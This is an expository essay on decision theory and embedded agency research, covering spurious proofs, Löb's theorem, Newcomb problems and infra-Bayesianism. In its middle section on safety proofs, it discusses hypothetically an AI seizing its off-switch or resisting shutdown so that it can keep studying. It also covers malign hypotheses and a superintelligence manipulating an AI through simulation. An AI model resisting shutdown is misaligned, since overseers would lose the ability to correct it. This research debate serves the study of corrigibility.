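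In the five-and-ten problem, let $P$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that $P$ is provable.
2. The agent finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0, and takes the five.
3. The universe pays out 5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
4. The agent doesn't take the ten. In standard logic a false statement implies anything, so "if it takes the 10 it gets 0" is true as well.
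5. So if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can prove this much by examining its own source code.
6. By Löb's theorem, $P$ is provable without any supposition. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, although it contains no logical mistake. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that the ten is worthless, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. Searching for longer makes the agent more likely to find the proof. One reader of *Embedded Agency* suggested a weaker logic in which false statements no longer imply everything. This would block the fourth step, but the agent would also have to do the rest of its reasoning in that logic.

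Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the agent take the five whenever it finds a proof. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what its actions lead to, starting with the shortest, and take whichever bill is better according to the proof it finds. In this simple universe it would take the ten, because the intended proof is very short. But in a universe that behaves identically and is harder to predict, the intended proof is longer while the spurious one is hardly any longer, so the agent may find the spurious one first.

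People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone imagining taking the five may think of an absurd explanation, such as "I'd have to be blind", but still sees that it would be a bad choice. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about the better option and cannot recover.

### Does uncertainty help?

Even if no real agent can be certain what it will do, that uncertainty doesn't ensure that it can judge its alternatives correctly. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that almost always turns left. It would turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, in which case it would be insane and would probably do other harmful things. Because the probability of turning right isn't zero, the agent can calculate what to expect from it, but it expects a disaster. If this is why it turns left, it hasn't learned anything about what lies to the right.

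The agent could instead occasionally take a random action, a method called ε-exploration. If it explores in 1 percent of rounds, it will have about ten trials in a thousand rounds from which to learn what the neglected action does. It must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those rounds as irrelevant to the others.

Random trials may still mislead an agent if someone else can predict its behavior. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft, so stealing could look profitable whenever the agent tries it as an experiment, even though an agent with a policy of stealing would never get the job.

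### Trusting a successor

Löb's theorem also makes it hard for an agent to trust a successor that reasons the same way. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms, that the action is safe. It wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check all the successor's future actions, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe.

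Let $S$ be the statement that a particular action is safe. The agent needs to prove $\Box S\to S$, but by Löb's theorem it can do so only if it can already prove $S$. So it can approve the successor only for actions it could have proved safe itself. This is the Löbian obstacle, which according to *Embedded Agency* makes it impossible to consistently trust anything more powerful than oneself.

The agent can avoid the obstacle by giving its successor weaker axioms. If its own axioms state that a smaller set is reliable, it can trust a successor that uses only that set. But a chain of ten successors needs ten layers of such statements at the start, and each generation can prove less than the one before, although an agent wants the opposite from self-improvement.

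### Learning to take one box

In 2018 Kosoy objected that decision puzzles usually take the agent's model of the world as given, whereas a learning agent has to build its model from experience.

Her example was Newcomb's problem. An agent may take only an opaque box, or take both that box and a second one that contains $1,000. A very powerful predictor called Omega has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Causal decision theory, which rates an action by its physical effects, recommends taking both, because the agent's choice can't change what is in the opaque box and the second box adds $1,000 either way. But agents who reason like this get $1,000, while those who take only the opaque box get $1,000,000.

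Now suppose AIXI has played this game 20 times, taking one box in ten rounds and both boxes in the other ten, in no particular order. It received $1,000,000 whenever it took one box and $1,000 whenever it took both. A very short program reproduces this record by paying $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two. A program in which the contents are unrelated to AIXI's choice must list which rounds had a full box, which takes nearly 20 extra bits. AIXI therefore gives that program only about a millionth of the weight it gives the short one, and takes one box from then on.

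The model AIXI has learned is physically wrong, because Omega fills the box before AIXI acts, but it is the right model for earning money. Kosoy concluded that one could regard AIXI as a causal decision theorist, as long as one remembers that the "causes" it learns are not physical.

AIXI has to try taking one box at some point. If it has always taken both, the opaque box has always been empty, and its record fits equally well with a program in which that box is empty whatever AIXI does. Taking one box as an experiment loses $1,000 if the box is empty and gains $999,000 if it is full. In a single round, the experiment is worthwhile if AIXI sees more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the million. With 100 rounds to go, a chance of about 1 in 100,000 is enough. A long future therefore gives AIXI more reason to test its starting belief and correct it if it is wrong, but an agent that plays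 only once has to rely on the belief it started with.

### Kosoy's hypothesis

Repeated Newcomb is an easy case because AIXI can summarise Omega's behaviour in a simple rule. In other problems the agent would have to model Omega itself, which it can't do if Omega can simulate the agent. Kosoy's working hypothesis in 2018 was that three developments would mostly solve or dissolve decision theory. The most important was a theory of agents that can learn in worlds more complex than themselves. The second was value learning, because she expected an AI that learns human values to pick up some of the answers from people. The third was a theory that allows for self-modification.

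One of Kosoy's two suggestions about self-modification was to treat it as another trap that the agent can avoid by delegating to a human advisor. At first, the AI would only propose changes, which the advisor would accept or reject. With each proposal, the AI would explain in ordinary language why the change is safe and useful. It would choose from explanations the advisor might have written, which is meant to prevent manipulation. The scheme avoids the Löbian obstacle without overcoming it, because the advisor's judgement replaces the agent's proof that its successor is trustworthy.

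Kosoy's second suggestion was to treat self-modification as a game whose players are all the versions the agent could become. The game's state includes which version is in control, and a modification passes control to another version. If theorists could prove that learning agents do well in such games, the result would also apply to agents that rewrite themselves. The players might even share a single goal, because the theorist can count any change of goal as a trap. Kosoy presented these as early observations and did not consider the topic a high priority.

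### Planning for a predictor

Some problems are harder than Newcomb's because the best plan requires an agent to do something that looks foolish when the time comes. *Embedded Agency* describes a card game like this, in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then gives his probability $p$ that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars.

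If Alice draws a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But Bob is good at working out how Alice reasons. If she shows low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high, so she will lose $1 whenever she draws a high card, an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows her card, Bob can only give a probability of one half that it is high, and she loses 25 cents every time.

Updateless decision theory, a proposal popular in MIRI's circle, recommends that an agent do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to, so Alice keeps her low card hidden. Demski and Garrabrant find this elegant but point out that it works only if the earlier self can foresee every situation that might arise. A real agent thinks of new possibilities as it goes along. Their analysis of choice thus leads them back to the problem of a world too large to model, which Kosoy wanted to solve first.

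On AXRP, Kosoy said that nobody had defined updateless decision theory with full mathematical precision before infra-Bayesianism, in which the agent plans for the worst case its hypothesis allows. In Newcomb's problem the agent is uncertain what Omega has predicted and assigns no probabilities to the possibilities. If it simply assumed the worst, it would take both boxes, because that guarantees $1,000 while one box guarantees nothing. Kosoy and Appel therefore add a rule that the agent receives infinite utility if Omega's prediction turns out to be wrong:

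| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite |
| Agent takes both | infinite | $1,000 |

The worst case is now $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for both, so the agent takes one. The infinite reward never conflicts with what the agent sees, since Omega is never wrong. Kosoy admitted the rule sounds strange but said she and Appel had later found a more natural version, in which a wrong prediction leads to an empty set of probability distributions, which represents a contradiction. By convention, the minimum over an empty set is infinite.

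*Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction, calls this device the "Nirvana trick". One reader suspected that the trick was only evidential decision theory under another name. Evidential decision theory rates an action by what an agent would expect on learning that it had taken that action. The reply was that the two agree exactly on Newcomb's problem but disagree on counterfactual mugging.

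In counterfactual mugging, Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay can expect

$$\tfrac12\times\$1{,}000{,}000-\tfrac12\times\$100=\$499{,}950$$

and an agent that would refuse can expect nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, an evidential decision theorist sees only a loss of $100 and refuses. So does a causal one. The infra-Bayesian agent pays, because its way of updating keeps track of what it would have won had the coin landed tails.

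Kosoy told Filan that this result holds generally for repeated problems that meet one further condition. If the agent's prior includes the right hypothesis about the predictor, its behaviour converges on the policy with the highest expected utility, given that the predictor is right. This explains how the agent comes to rely on the hypothesis that the predictor is accurate, but not where that hypothesis comes from.

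### Choices that the agent never faces

The further condition, pseudocausality, is that an agent's payoff can't depend on what it would do in a situation that has no chance of happening. A version of Newcomb's problem with a transparent box violates it. The agent can see whether the million is there before it chooses, and Omega fills the box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the million.

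The best plan is to take only the box that may hold a million dollars, even if it is empty. An agent that would take both boxes if it saw the million, but only that box if it were empty, gets nothing, because Omega leaves the box empty for it. The agent acts as the best plan prescribes when it sees the empty box. Its mistake is that it would take both boxes if it saw the million, which never happens.

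The same feature makes the infra-Bayesian agent fail. Suppose Omega wrongly predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the million, and leaves the box empty. Nothing that happens afterwards can show the prediction was wrong, so nothing triggers the infinite reward, and the worst case includes an empty box. If Omega's decision instead depends on what the agent does when the box is *empty*, the difficulty disappears, because Omega can't show an empty box to an agent that would respond by proving its prediction false.

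Kosoy described two repairs and called both a little hacky. One assigns infinitely small probabilities to situations that never happen, which makes the mathematics much more complicated. The other adds some randomness, so that the box is occasionally full whatever Omega predicted. A wrong prediction then has some chance of being revealed, which is enough to restore the infinite reward. She noted that learning agents often need random exploration anyway, but saw no deep philosophical reason for adding it here.

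*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* replaces infinite rewards with "contributions", which are like probability distributions except that their total may be less than 1. The agent tries to keep its losses low, and any history in which Omega turns out to be wrong loses its weight and so adds nothing to the expected loss. Suppose the transparent box is full 1 percent of the time regardless of the prediction. If Omega misjudges an honest agent and leaves the box empty the rest of the time, the 1 percent of cases that would expose the error drop out and 99 percent of the weight remains. This gives the agent little protection in one round. But the weights of successive rounds multiply, and after 460 such rounds less than 1 percent is left, since

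$$0.99^{460}\approx 0.0098$$

The agent therefore gives almost no weight to a long series of wrong predictions when it plans, and over many rounds it can rely on Omega being right.

Pseudocausality can also serve as a standard of fairness. Theorists can defeat any agent by inventing a world that punishes it for being the type of agent it is, so some problems aren't worth solving. Kosoy reported Yudkowsky's proposal that a problem is fair if the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on the algorithm it uses to decide. Infra-Bayesianism needs a stricter rule, under which the outcome also can't depend on what the agent would do in situations with zero probability. Kosoy thought this might be good enough but wasn't sure. The risk is that theorists will dismiss the problems a theory fails on as unfair instead of learning from them.

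The guarantee still doesn't cover true one-shot problems. An agent can learn what sort of game it is in without exact repetition, by watching others play or by hearing from someone it has reason to trust. If it has no such evidence, its choice depends on its prior.

Kosoy's 2018 hypothesis has held up well for predictors that an agent meets often enough to learn about. She thinks it extends to puzzles about mathematics, such as a version of counterfactual mugging in which the coin is a calculation whose result the agent doesn't know. She told Filan that an infra-Bayesian agent could learn about such calculations by running programs. In 2018 she had listed decision-theoretic paradoxes as one of AIXI's four flaws, but they aren't among the five key problems in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*.

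### How far Demski came to agree

In 2021 Demski wrote that he had considered the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled" for about a year, apart from some mathematics, though he later added that he should have put this more modestly. He believed that an agent should expect the same results from an action as it would expect on learning that it had taken the action. Otherwise, someone could offer it a set of bets on which it is certain to lose overall. This view is close to evidential decision theory, but Demski thought evidential decision theory failed on a puzzle called Troll Bridge.

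In Troll Bridge, an agent gets 10 points for crossing a bridge safely and 0 for staying put. If the agent crosses and its logic is inconsistent, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent loses 10 points. Suppose the agent could prove that crossing leads to an explosion. If it crossed anyway, it must also have proved that crossing was worthwhile, so its logic would be inconsistent and the troll would blow up the bridge. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove that crossing leads to an explosion, and it never crosses, even though its logic is sound and the troll would have let it pass.

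Demski's solution was to separate the two kinds of expectation while making sure they agree in practice. Inside the hypothetical argument, an agent that has "proved" that crossing is bad may still expect 10 points from it and cross for that reason. Its crossing is then no longer a sign of inconsistency, so the argument fails. One reader objected that a new troll could test the consistency of whatever system produces these expectations. Demski hoped to prevent this by not letting a proof determine the agent's expectations, but he had not yet constructed a theory that does this.

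Demski turned to learning to keep an agent's expectations in agreement with reality. He showed why this is difficult with a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the two boxes hold $1 and $10. An agent that takes one box gets $10 but believes it would have got $11 by taking both. If it takes both and gets $1, it concludes that taking one would have got it nothing. Each belief is about an action the agent didn't take that time, so no observation can refute it. AIXI can't get stuck this way, because the payout in its programs depends only on the action it feeds in. Demski wanted to restrict an agent's counterfactual beliefs so that experience could correct them. He thought it irrational for an agent to keep believing that taking one box pays less when its own record shows that it pays more.

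Demski's position had moved much closer to Kosoy's. He argued that a theory of counterfactuals needs a learning theory to explain why anyone should expect the counterfactuals to be right. He wanted his agents to experiment only when the information was worth what they would give up to get it, as infra-Bayesian agents do, and he expected to need assumptions about traps. In the comments on his essay, he wrote that a convincing optimality result should rule out a wide range of decision-theoretic paradoxes. He reported that Garrabrant was more doubtful and suspected that probability is the wrong concept for thinking about the consequences of one's own actions. Demski expected that even if his own approach worked, it would not settle how to act on commitments made before learning mathematical facts, or how several rational agents should deal with one another.

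In the same discussion, Kosoy questioned Demski's argument from losing bets, asking why an agent should care about being exploited by traders it could never meet. Demski accepted this as a weakness, but thought the method had led to too many good results to give up. He objected that infra-Bayesianism doesn't "respect logic", meaning that it doesn't require an agent to be certain of whatever it can prove. Kosoy asked for a simple scenario in which an infra-Bayesian agent would fail for this reason.

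Demski didn't have one, and said he wasn't claiming such agents would fail. He thought they would quite plausibly handle Troll Bridge perfectly well, because they would eventually discard any hypothesis that led them to the wrong choice. But their success wouldn't teach anyone what the correct reasoning is. He claimed that this insight mattered to anyone who wants to understand counterfactuals, but not that it was likely to be necessary for making AI safe.

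Kosoy later gave a stronger reason to want that insight. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she argues that an AI is probably misaligned if its designers don't understand some aspect of its intelligent agency. An agent that crosses Troll Bridge by reasoning that nobody can explain would seem to be such a case.

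## Can a proof settle a question whose terms are still unclear?

Demski's complaint that success on Troll Bridge wouldn't teach anyone the correct reasoning resembles one that Byrnes makes about proofs of safety. Byrnes's example is an AI's off-switch. Almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to keep running, so researchers expect it to be hard to build one that reliably lets people turn it off, a property they call corrigibility. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, he describes how Kosoy's strategy might deal with the problem:

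1. Choose an objective on which an AI that seized its off-switch would score badly.
2. Prove a regret bound for that objective.
3. Conclude that the AI won't seize the switch, because that would violate the bound.

Byrnes can't point to a flaw in this argument. But whenever he thinks about an algorithm that might plausibly become a general intelligence, he finds it very hard to make it provably corrigible, whereas here corrigibility is "magically pulled out of a hat".

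### What a proof can cover

Kosoy answered with an analogy from cryptography. Theorems show that if a mathematical assumption holds, a protocol is secure against every attack within the model, so cryptographers don't have to list the attacks. She doesn't consider this too easy, because the theorems take a lot of work and depend on assumptions that nobody can prove, although cryptographers are confident in them.

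In Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme, the owner publishes a number $n$, the product of two secret primes. To send a message $m$, someone squares it, divides by $n$ and transmits the remainder. With $n=77$, the message 10 becomes 23, because $10^2=77+23$. An eavesdropper needs a number below 77 whose square leaves the remainder 23, and there are four: 10, 32, 45 and 67.

Suppose somebody has a method for finding such numbers. We can choose 10 ourselves, give the method 23, and expect it to return 32 or 45 half the time. These differ from 10 by 22 and 35, which share the factors 11 and 7 with 77, so we have found the secret primes. Any method of reading the messages is therefore a method of factoring $n$. If nobody can factor large numbers, no such method exists, and we can prove this without describing any particular method.

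The same calculation can also break the scheme, because an attacker who persuades the owner to decrypt 23 and reveal the answer may use it to learn the primes. Rabin's theorem remains true, but it covers attackers who only eavesdrop, and this one can also get messages decrypted.

Kosoy's analogy therefore answers the charge that a safety proof is suspicious if it never mentions the dangers, but it doesn't show that the model behind the proof includes everything that matters. In the off-switch argument, much of the difficulty is in the first step. If the model has no event that corresponds to seizing the switch, or the objective doesn't penalise it, the regret bound provides no protection. Kosoy checks for such gaps by considering how a proposal would deal with a particular known danger, to see whether she has accidentally assumed the problem away.

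### Can anyone prove the bound?

Byrnes also doubts the second step. Existing proofs of regret bounds look like ordinary statistics, but he thinks proving such bounds for highly capable algorithms, if it can be done at all, will require discussing the dangers at length.

One of his examples is an ontological crisis, in which an agent improves its picture of the world and finds that the things it valued no longer appear in it. An agent that values diamonds may come to describe the world in terms of quantum fields. Suppose some type of AI can cope with this only if it has a special component, and does badly at its task without it. Nobody could then prove a good regret bound for all AIs of that type, because the ones without the component would be counterexamples. A theorist would have to assume the component in the proof and explain what it does. This reasoning is valid, but it depends on the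 supposition. Kosoy dislikes the term "ontological crisis", but she agrees that theorists need to understand how an agent can value things it doesn't observe.

Byrnes thinks the main obstacle will be inner misalignment, where an AI pursues something other than the objective its developers trained it on. He looks for this problem in Kosoy's Hippocratic protocol, in which the AI predicts what its user will do and how she will later rate her chances of success. He accepts that the system is safe if these predictions are accurate enough.

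But accurate predictions may require a dangerous kind of thinking. To predict that a user will type a new idea about AI safety, the AI must already have had the idea and worked out its consequences. Byrnes doubts that an algorithm can do this by updating the probabilities on a list of hypotheses. He compares developing new concepts to learning a video game, in which a player tries many moves and often finds out only later which ones were good. The AI would have to set itself subgoals, plan its studies and learn which of its own thoughts are productive. While helping someone invent a microscope, it might decide to study an abstract branch of geometry because it could be relevant to lenses. It might also realise that it can't finish studying if someone turns it off, and the off-switch problem would return in the part of the system that was only supposed to make predictions.

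Kosoy agreed that a capable learner has to learn how to think, and said her work on agents that can run programs is an attempt to formalise this. She disagreed that her theory leaves no room for inner misalignment, which in her terms takes the form of malign hypotheses in the prior.

Suppose a malign hypothesis makes the same predictions as the true one for a million steps. No evidence from those steps can change the odds between them, so if the malign hypothesis started with nine times the weight of the true one, it still has nine times the weight at the end. It then predicts that a fatal action is harmless. This one mistake leads the agent into a trap, even though the average error rate is only about one in a million.

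This translation makes the problem more precise, but it also supports part of Byrnes's case. A regret bound is useful for safety only if the prior doesn't give too much weight to malign hypotheses, so someone has to address those hypotheses directly. Kosoy may still be right that one general argument can address all of them, as in cryptography.

She also denied considering only simple, Bayesian algorithms. She claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including those based on deep neural networks, has regret that vanishes at long horizons relative to some natural prior. Theorists can't yet describe the right prior for deep learning. Even if her claim is true, it doesn't make a system safe, because nobody can check an unknown prior for malign hypotheses.

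Byrnes, who rated his own confidence as low, conceded that the two approaches can converge. A researcher who starts with an algorithm and proves that it has a good property can call that property a desideratum. Someone who starts with desiderata usually has particular algorithms and failures in mind, which help in choosing requirements that are sufficient and possible to meet. Byrnes also wants theorems, but about whether an AI's goals stay aligned as it learns and thinks. He expects that proving them will require a theory of how the concepts in the AI's model refer to things in the world.

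### A theory of which programs are running

Malign hypotheses partly motivated infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory of agents that consider themselves part of the physical world. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes an AI called Kappa in our universe and a superintelligence called Mu in a hypothetical one. Mu wants to influence our universe, so it simulates Kappa's surroundings. Kappa has to consider that it may be in the simulation.

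An agent like AIXI needs "bridge rules", which translate the laws of physics into the agent's observations. These rules make a hypothesis much longer. Mu can arrange the simulation so that its bridge rules are short. If this saves 100 bits, Kappa will consider the simulation about $2^{100}$, or $10^{30}$, times as likely as the real world. Mu can then make the simulation depart from reality at a moment chosen so that Kappa does something irreversible that benefits Mu.

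Bridge rules also lead to strange beliefs about ordinary events. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy gave Filan the example of an AI whose camera is covered with a towel. "Every pixel is black" is a very short description, so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change at that moment is barely longer than one in which they don't. A physicist would dismiss the idea that the laws had changed at once, because a camera is a complicated object with no special role in nature.

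Physicalist hypotheses need no bridge rules. Each one describes the physical universe together with the outputs of programs, and says how the two are related. A program is running if the universe would look different had its output been different. Suppose a lamp would be lit with probability 90 percent if a program's output were 0, and 30 percent if it were 1. The two distributions have an overlap of

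$$\min(0.9,\,0.3)+\min(0.1,\,0.7)=0.4$$

so there is at most a 40 percent chance that the program isn't running. The agent finds itself by looking for its own source code. A hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room if the universe would look different depending on what the agent's code does when its input is a red room.

The agent values computations instead of particles or observations. It can care about a person it never sees, because that person's life is also a computation. To the agent, a perfect simulation is as good as the original, and the number of identical copies makes no difference. Kosoy defends this last point by saying that she sees no clear line between one computer and two. A machine that does every calculation twice to catch errors might count as two copies, and so might one with thicker wires.

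### The monotonicity principle

In its original form, the theory also restricts what an agent can value. An agent can be certain that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Whether the agent describes the world in terms of tennis balls, atoms or quantum fields, a finer description might reveal more programs. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes that any program it dislikes is already running somewhere.

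For example, one program simulates a happy life, and the agent loses 10 points if it never runs. Another simulates torture, and the agent loses 10 points if it does run. The worst-case losses are:

| | Agent runs the program | Agent doesn't run it |
|---|---|---|
| Happy life | 0 | 10 |
| Torture | 10 | 10 |

Under the monotonicity principle, an agent can't prefer that fewer programs run, so it has a reason to run the first program but no reason to avoid the second. For a selfish agent, death is always the worst outcome, and an extra copy of itself can never make things worse. An unselfish agent can't prefer an empty universe to one full of suffering.

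Most people can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, a critique on LessWrong, gives the example of an agent that can give a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing him for a hundred years. The agent assumes this torture is already happening in countless places it can't see, such as inside quarks, so one more instance hardly matters. It also assumes there is no ice cream in the quarks, because ice cream is good, so it creates the person and tortures him to give the child one.

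According to the critique, infra-Bayesianism itself is at fault, because the same thing happens without physicalism if the badness of identical torments grows more slowly than their number. Suppose the badness of $n$ copies is $\sqrt n$. If the agent assumes that a trillion copies already exist, one more adds

$$\sqrt{10^{12}+1}-\sqrt{10^{12}}\approx 0.0000005$$

of the badness of the first. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent also assumes that anything at all might be running somewhere, which is a choice made in physicalism and isn't part of infra-Bayesianism.

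Kosoy and Appel acknowledged from the start that the principle conflicts with human preferences, and suggested four responses. They thought the most plausible was that humans aren't perfect physicalists, since there was no evolutionary pressure to make them so. The theory might also be wrong, or an agent might never be certain that death is the end, and so could prefer death to something terrible. They considered accepting the principle and all its consequences the least plausible response.

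They also thought that an AI with this flaw might cause little harm in practice. If it had learned its user's values, it would go wrong mainly when it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse. They said this needed more careful analysis. In her interview with Filan, Kosoy called monotonicity the "weirdest and most controversial" part of the theory. About a year after the original publication, she still considered it the strongest objection, and every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange.

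*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the principle, using mathematics that Kosoy worked out, so an agent can now want a program not to run. Under the new definition, the agent assumes that a program isn't running unless the agent's hypothesis contains a reason it must be.

With this change, more information can lead an agent to a conclusion it had previously ruled out. Suppose an agent knows nothing about a program's output or its connection to the physical world. Under the new definition, it is confident that the program isn't running. If its hypothesis then becomes more specific and fixes the output at 1, the definition implies that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar repair when they first published the theory, but rejected it as a "cheap way to escape monotonicity" that would have this defect and would probably interfere with learning.

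This looks more like a concept formalised too early than like mathematics correcting a mistaken intuition. The principle followed from one definition of a running program, and Kosoy changed that definition and kept the rest of the theory. The original definition also had no record of success that might have outweighed the intuition. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls the missing connection to learning theory the biggest remaining gap, because nobody has defined regret for a physicalist agent, let alone proved a bound. Kosoy's own standard is that a theory should agree with intuition where intuition is reliable, and the judgement that it is wrong to torture someone for an ice cream is among the most reliable moral judgements.

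The formalism was still useful, because it revealed a conflict that nobody would have noticed by thinking about suffering alone. Theorists want agents to be able to value the absence of a program, and they also want more specific beliefs never to bring back possibilities that vaguer ones had excluded. Neither definition satisfies both. Kosoy also thinks part of the principle will still hold as a fact about learning. An agent may be able to learn that a program is running but not become confident that it isn't, which limits what anyone can guarantee.

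### Clarified or only renamed?

Deconfusion has the opposite weakness. A researcher can introduce a new term and feel less confused when the term has only moved the difficulty elsewhere. Demski's view that counterfactuals were mostly settled, for instance, may have been justified, but it gave others no evidence they could check.

MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* gives a standard for rejecting theories: a model can be unrealistic in ways that don't matter, but it fails if it is too different from the thing it is supposed to explain. AIXI is informative about agents that roughly follow Bayes' rule with a good enough set of hypotheses, but an embedded agent also has to solve other kinds of problems. We can use this standard to reject a concept, but not to establish that a new one succeeds.

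A better sign of success is that people can use the new concept to decide cases they used to argue about. Cantor's definition of size did this for infinite collections. In discussions of embedded agency, people argue about whether a bacterium has a model of the world or observers merely choose to describe it that way. One researcher proposed a set of equations that a physical system must satisfy to count as having a particular probabilistic model. Only some systems satisfy them, and a system that comes close has an approximate model. This makes the question definite, but someone still has to show that the equations capture what people meant by having a model.

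Such a test is a small desideratum. A researcher who writes the test only after finding the concept can easily choose one the concept will pass. Logical induction is more convincing partly because earlier writers had already listed many of the properties it turned out to have.

### Is there a simple theory to find?

Both strategies assume that there is something fairly simple to discover about intelligent agents. In her 2018 agenda, Kosoy argued that human history supports this assumption. If intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, each for a different problem, evolution would have given our ancestors almost nothing but tricks for surviving in their own environment, and it would be astonishing that their descendants landed on the Moon. But if one simple algorithm can solve a very wide range of problems, evolution might well have found it while selecting for survival.

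A reader suggested a third possibility, that intelligence consists of many innovations, each of which helps a little with a fairly broad range of tasks. The human body seems to work this way. It can climb, throw and build, but no single principle explains its design. Kosoy thought one did, since a spine, jointed limbs, feet, and hands with fingers are enough for nearly everything people do with their bodies, and the remaining details make the body more efficient.

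She accepted that the reader's view was plausible, but expected only a few innovations to matter if theorists looked at the broad pattern and ignored, for example, polynomial differences in running time. Those differences can be enormous, as they are in her delegation theorem. Engineers could therefore learn very little about which systems will work from a theory that is right about the broad pattern.

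In September 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo named the assumption "realism about rationality". He contrasted momentum, which has an exact formula, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is just as important to biology, but no simple equation can calculate it from an organism's traits, because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Realists about rationality expect intelligence to be like momentum, but Ngo suspected that it is more like fitness. He pointed out that human thought is messy, and so are the neural networks that come closest to it.

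The comparison with fitness helps Ngo less than it may seem to, because biologists have exact theories of what differences in fitness do, even though they can't calculate fitness from an animal's traits. If a gene gives its carriers 1 percent more offspring, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers in a simple population rises by 1 percent each generation, and the gene spreads from 1 percent of the population to 99 percent in about 920 generations. A theory of agents might similarly include proofs of what follows from learning well, even if it couldn't predict which brain or program will learn well. Kosoy could use such a theory, but a safety engineer would still have to find out whether a particular machine satisfied its assumptions.

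ricraz and Kosoy argued about the essay directly, ricraz being Ngo's name on the forum. Kosoy claimed that realism is what we should expect from Occam's razor. Ngo felt some of the force of this but could also imagine a world in which it was false. Most human reasoning, he wrote, doesn't resemble mathematics. People connect vague concepts and recognise useful patterns, and nobody is close to formalising how they do it. Occam's razor is a good reason to try simple theories first, but it can't guarantee that one of them is accurate enough to use.

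Demski didn't think his case for this research depended on realism, and said that giving it up wouldn't much change his view of how important MIRI's work was. If AI developers can produce capable systems without understanding them, people have a reason to understand agency whether or not the theory is simple. Another researcher answered that Demski's case needs three more claims: that we can learn more about rational agents than we already know, that this will help us build AI systems we understand better, and that it will happen in time to affect real ones. The last two are harder to believe if the theory is less simple, so realism still matters to Demski's argument. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, on Issa Rice's wiki, the participants don't agree on what they are disagreeing about, which is why the title includes "something like".

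Ngo has since adopted a position very close to the one he had criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he writes that "the principles of agency are scale-free", meaning that the same principles apply to a single mind and to a whole society, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can help with AI alignment. His hope differs from Kosoy's and Demski's because it relies on observing many kinds of agents as well as on theorems.

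A more technical objection began as a comment on "Embedded World-Models". In *When does rationality-as-search have nontrivial implications?*, nostalgebraist argues that taking embedded agents seriously will make theories of ideal reasoning irrelevant or useless. Many of these theories start with a set $S$ of strategies that an agent could carry out, and define the ideal as a rule $R$: "find the best strategy in $S$, given what you have observed, and follow it". $R$ is usually too demanding to belong to $S$. In AIXI's method of prediction, for instance, $S$ contains computable predictors, but $R$ is not computable.

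Any agent someone builds will be one strategy in $S$. If it averages over several hypotheses, that averaging is part of the strategy. The ideal describes only the extra benefit of a search that no real agent can perform. Nostalgebraist compares this to advising a chess player to consult every possible player and weight their suggestions by their past results. An excellent player may choose the same moves, but isn't following the advice, even approximately.

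One reader gave a counterexample from chess programs. Perfect play would require searching every possible continuation. No computer can do this, but programs play well by searching a few moves ahead and estimating who is winning. Nostalgebraist replied that there are many ways to approximate an ideal, and the ideal doesn't explain why some work better than others. The same is true of infinite series. Ten terms of one series for $\pi$ give 3.04, while four terms of another give 3.1412, although both have the same limit.

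Another reader pointed to the work on reflective oracles, in which the best strategies belong to the same class as the strategies they compete against. Nostalgebraist hadn't known of these results but agreed they were relevant. The results show that agents can avoid the gap between $R$ and $S$, but only if they have an oracle that no computer can implement.

The objection is less damaging to regret bounds. Such a bound applies to a particular algorithm, so it can explain why one way of cutting the search short is better than another, if the algorithm is fast enough to be in $S$. Kosoy's strong feasibility requirement is exactly this condition, but nobody has met it for rich classes of hypotheses. Demski and Garrabrant also want a theory of an agent in $S$, since Emmy is one. But logical induction, MIRI's best-known theorem, describes a reasoner that runs more slowly than any of the traders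 it has to withstand.

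## How does each side tell whether it is making progress?

The two camps judge logical induction differently. Kosoy and Soares disagree about what a result is for, not about the mathematics. Soares valued logical induction as a sign that his colleagues had become less confused. Kosoy judges it by its guarantees, which don't cover action or give useful rates of convergence. She adds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a logical inductor never uses what it has learned to improve its own way of learning.

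### Kosoy's criteria

Kosoy starts with plausible assumptions and tries to build a theory on them. If the theory is rich, fits with other fields, explains things or is useful in practice, she counts that as evidence that it is on the right track.

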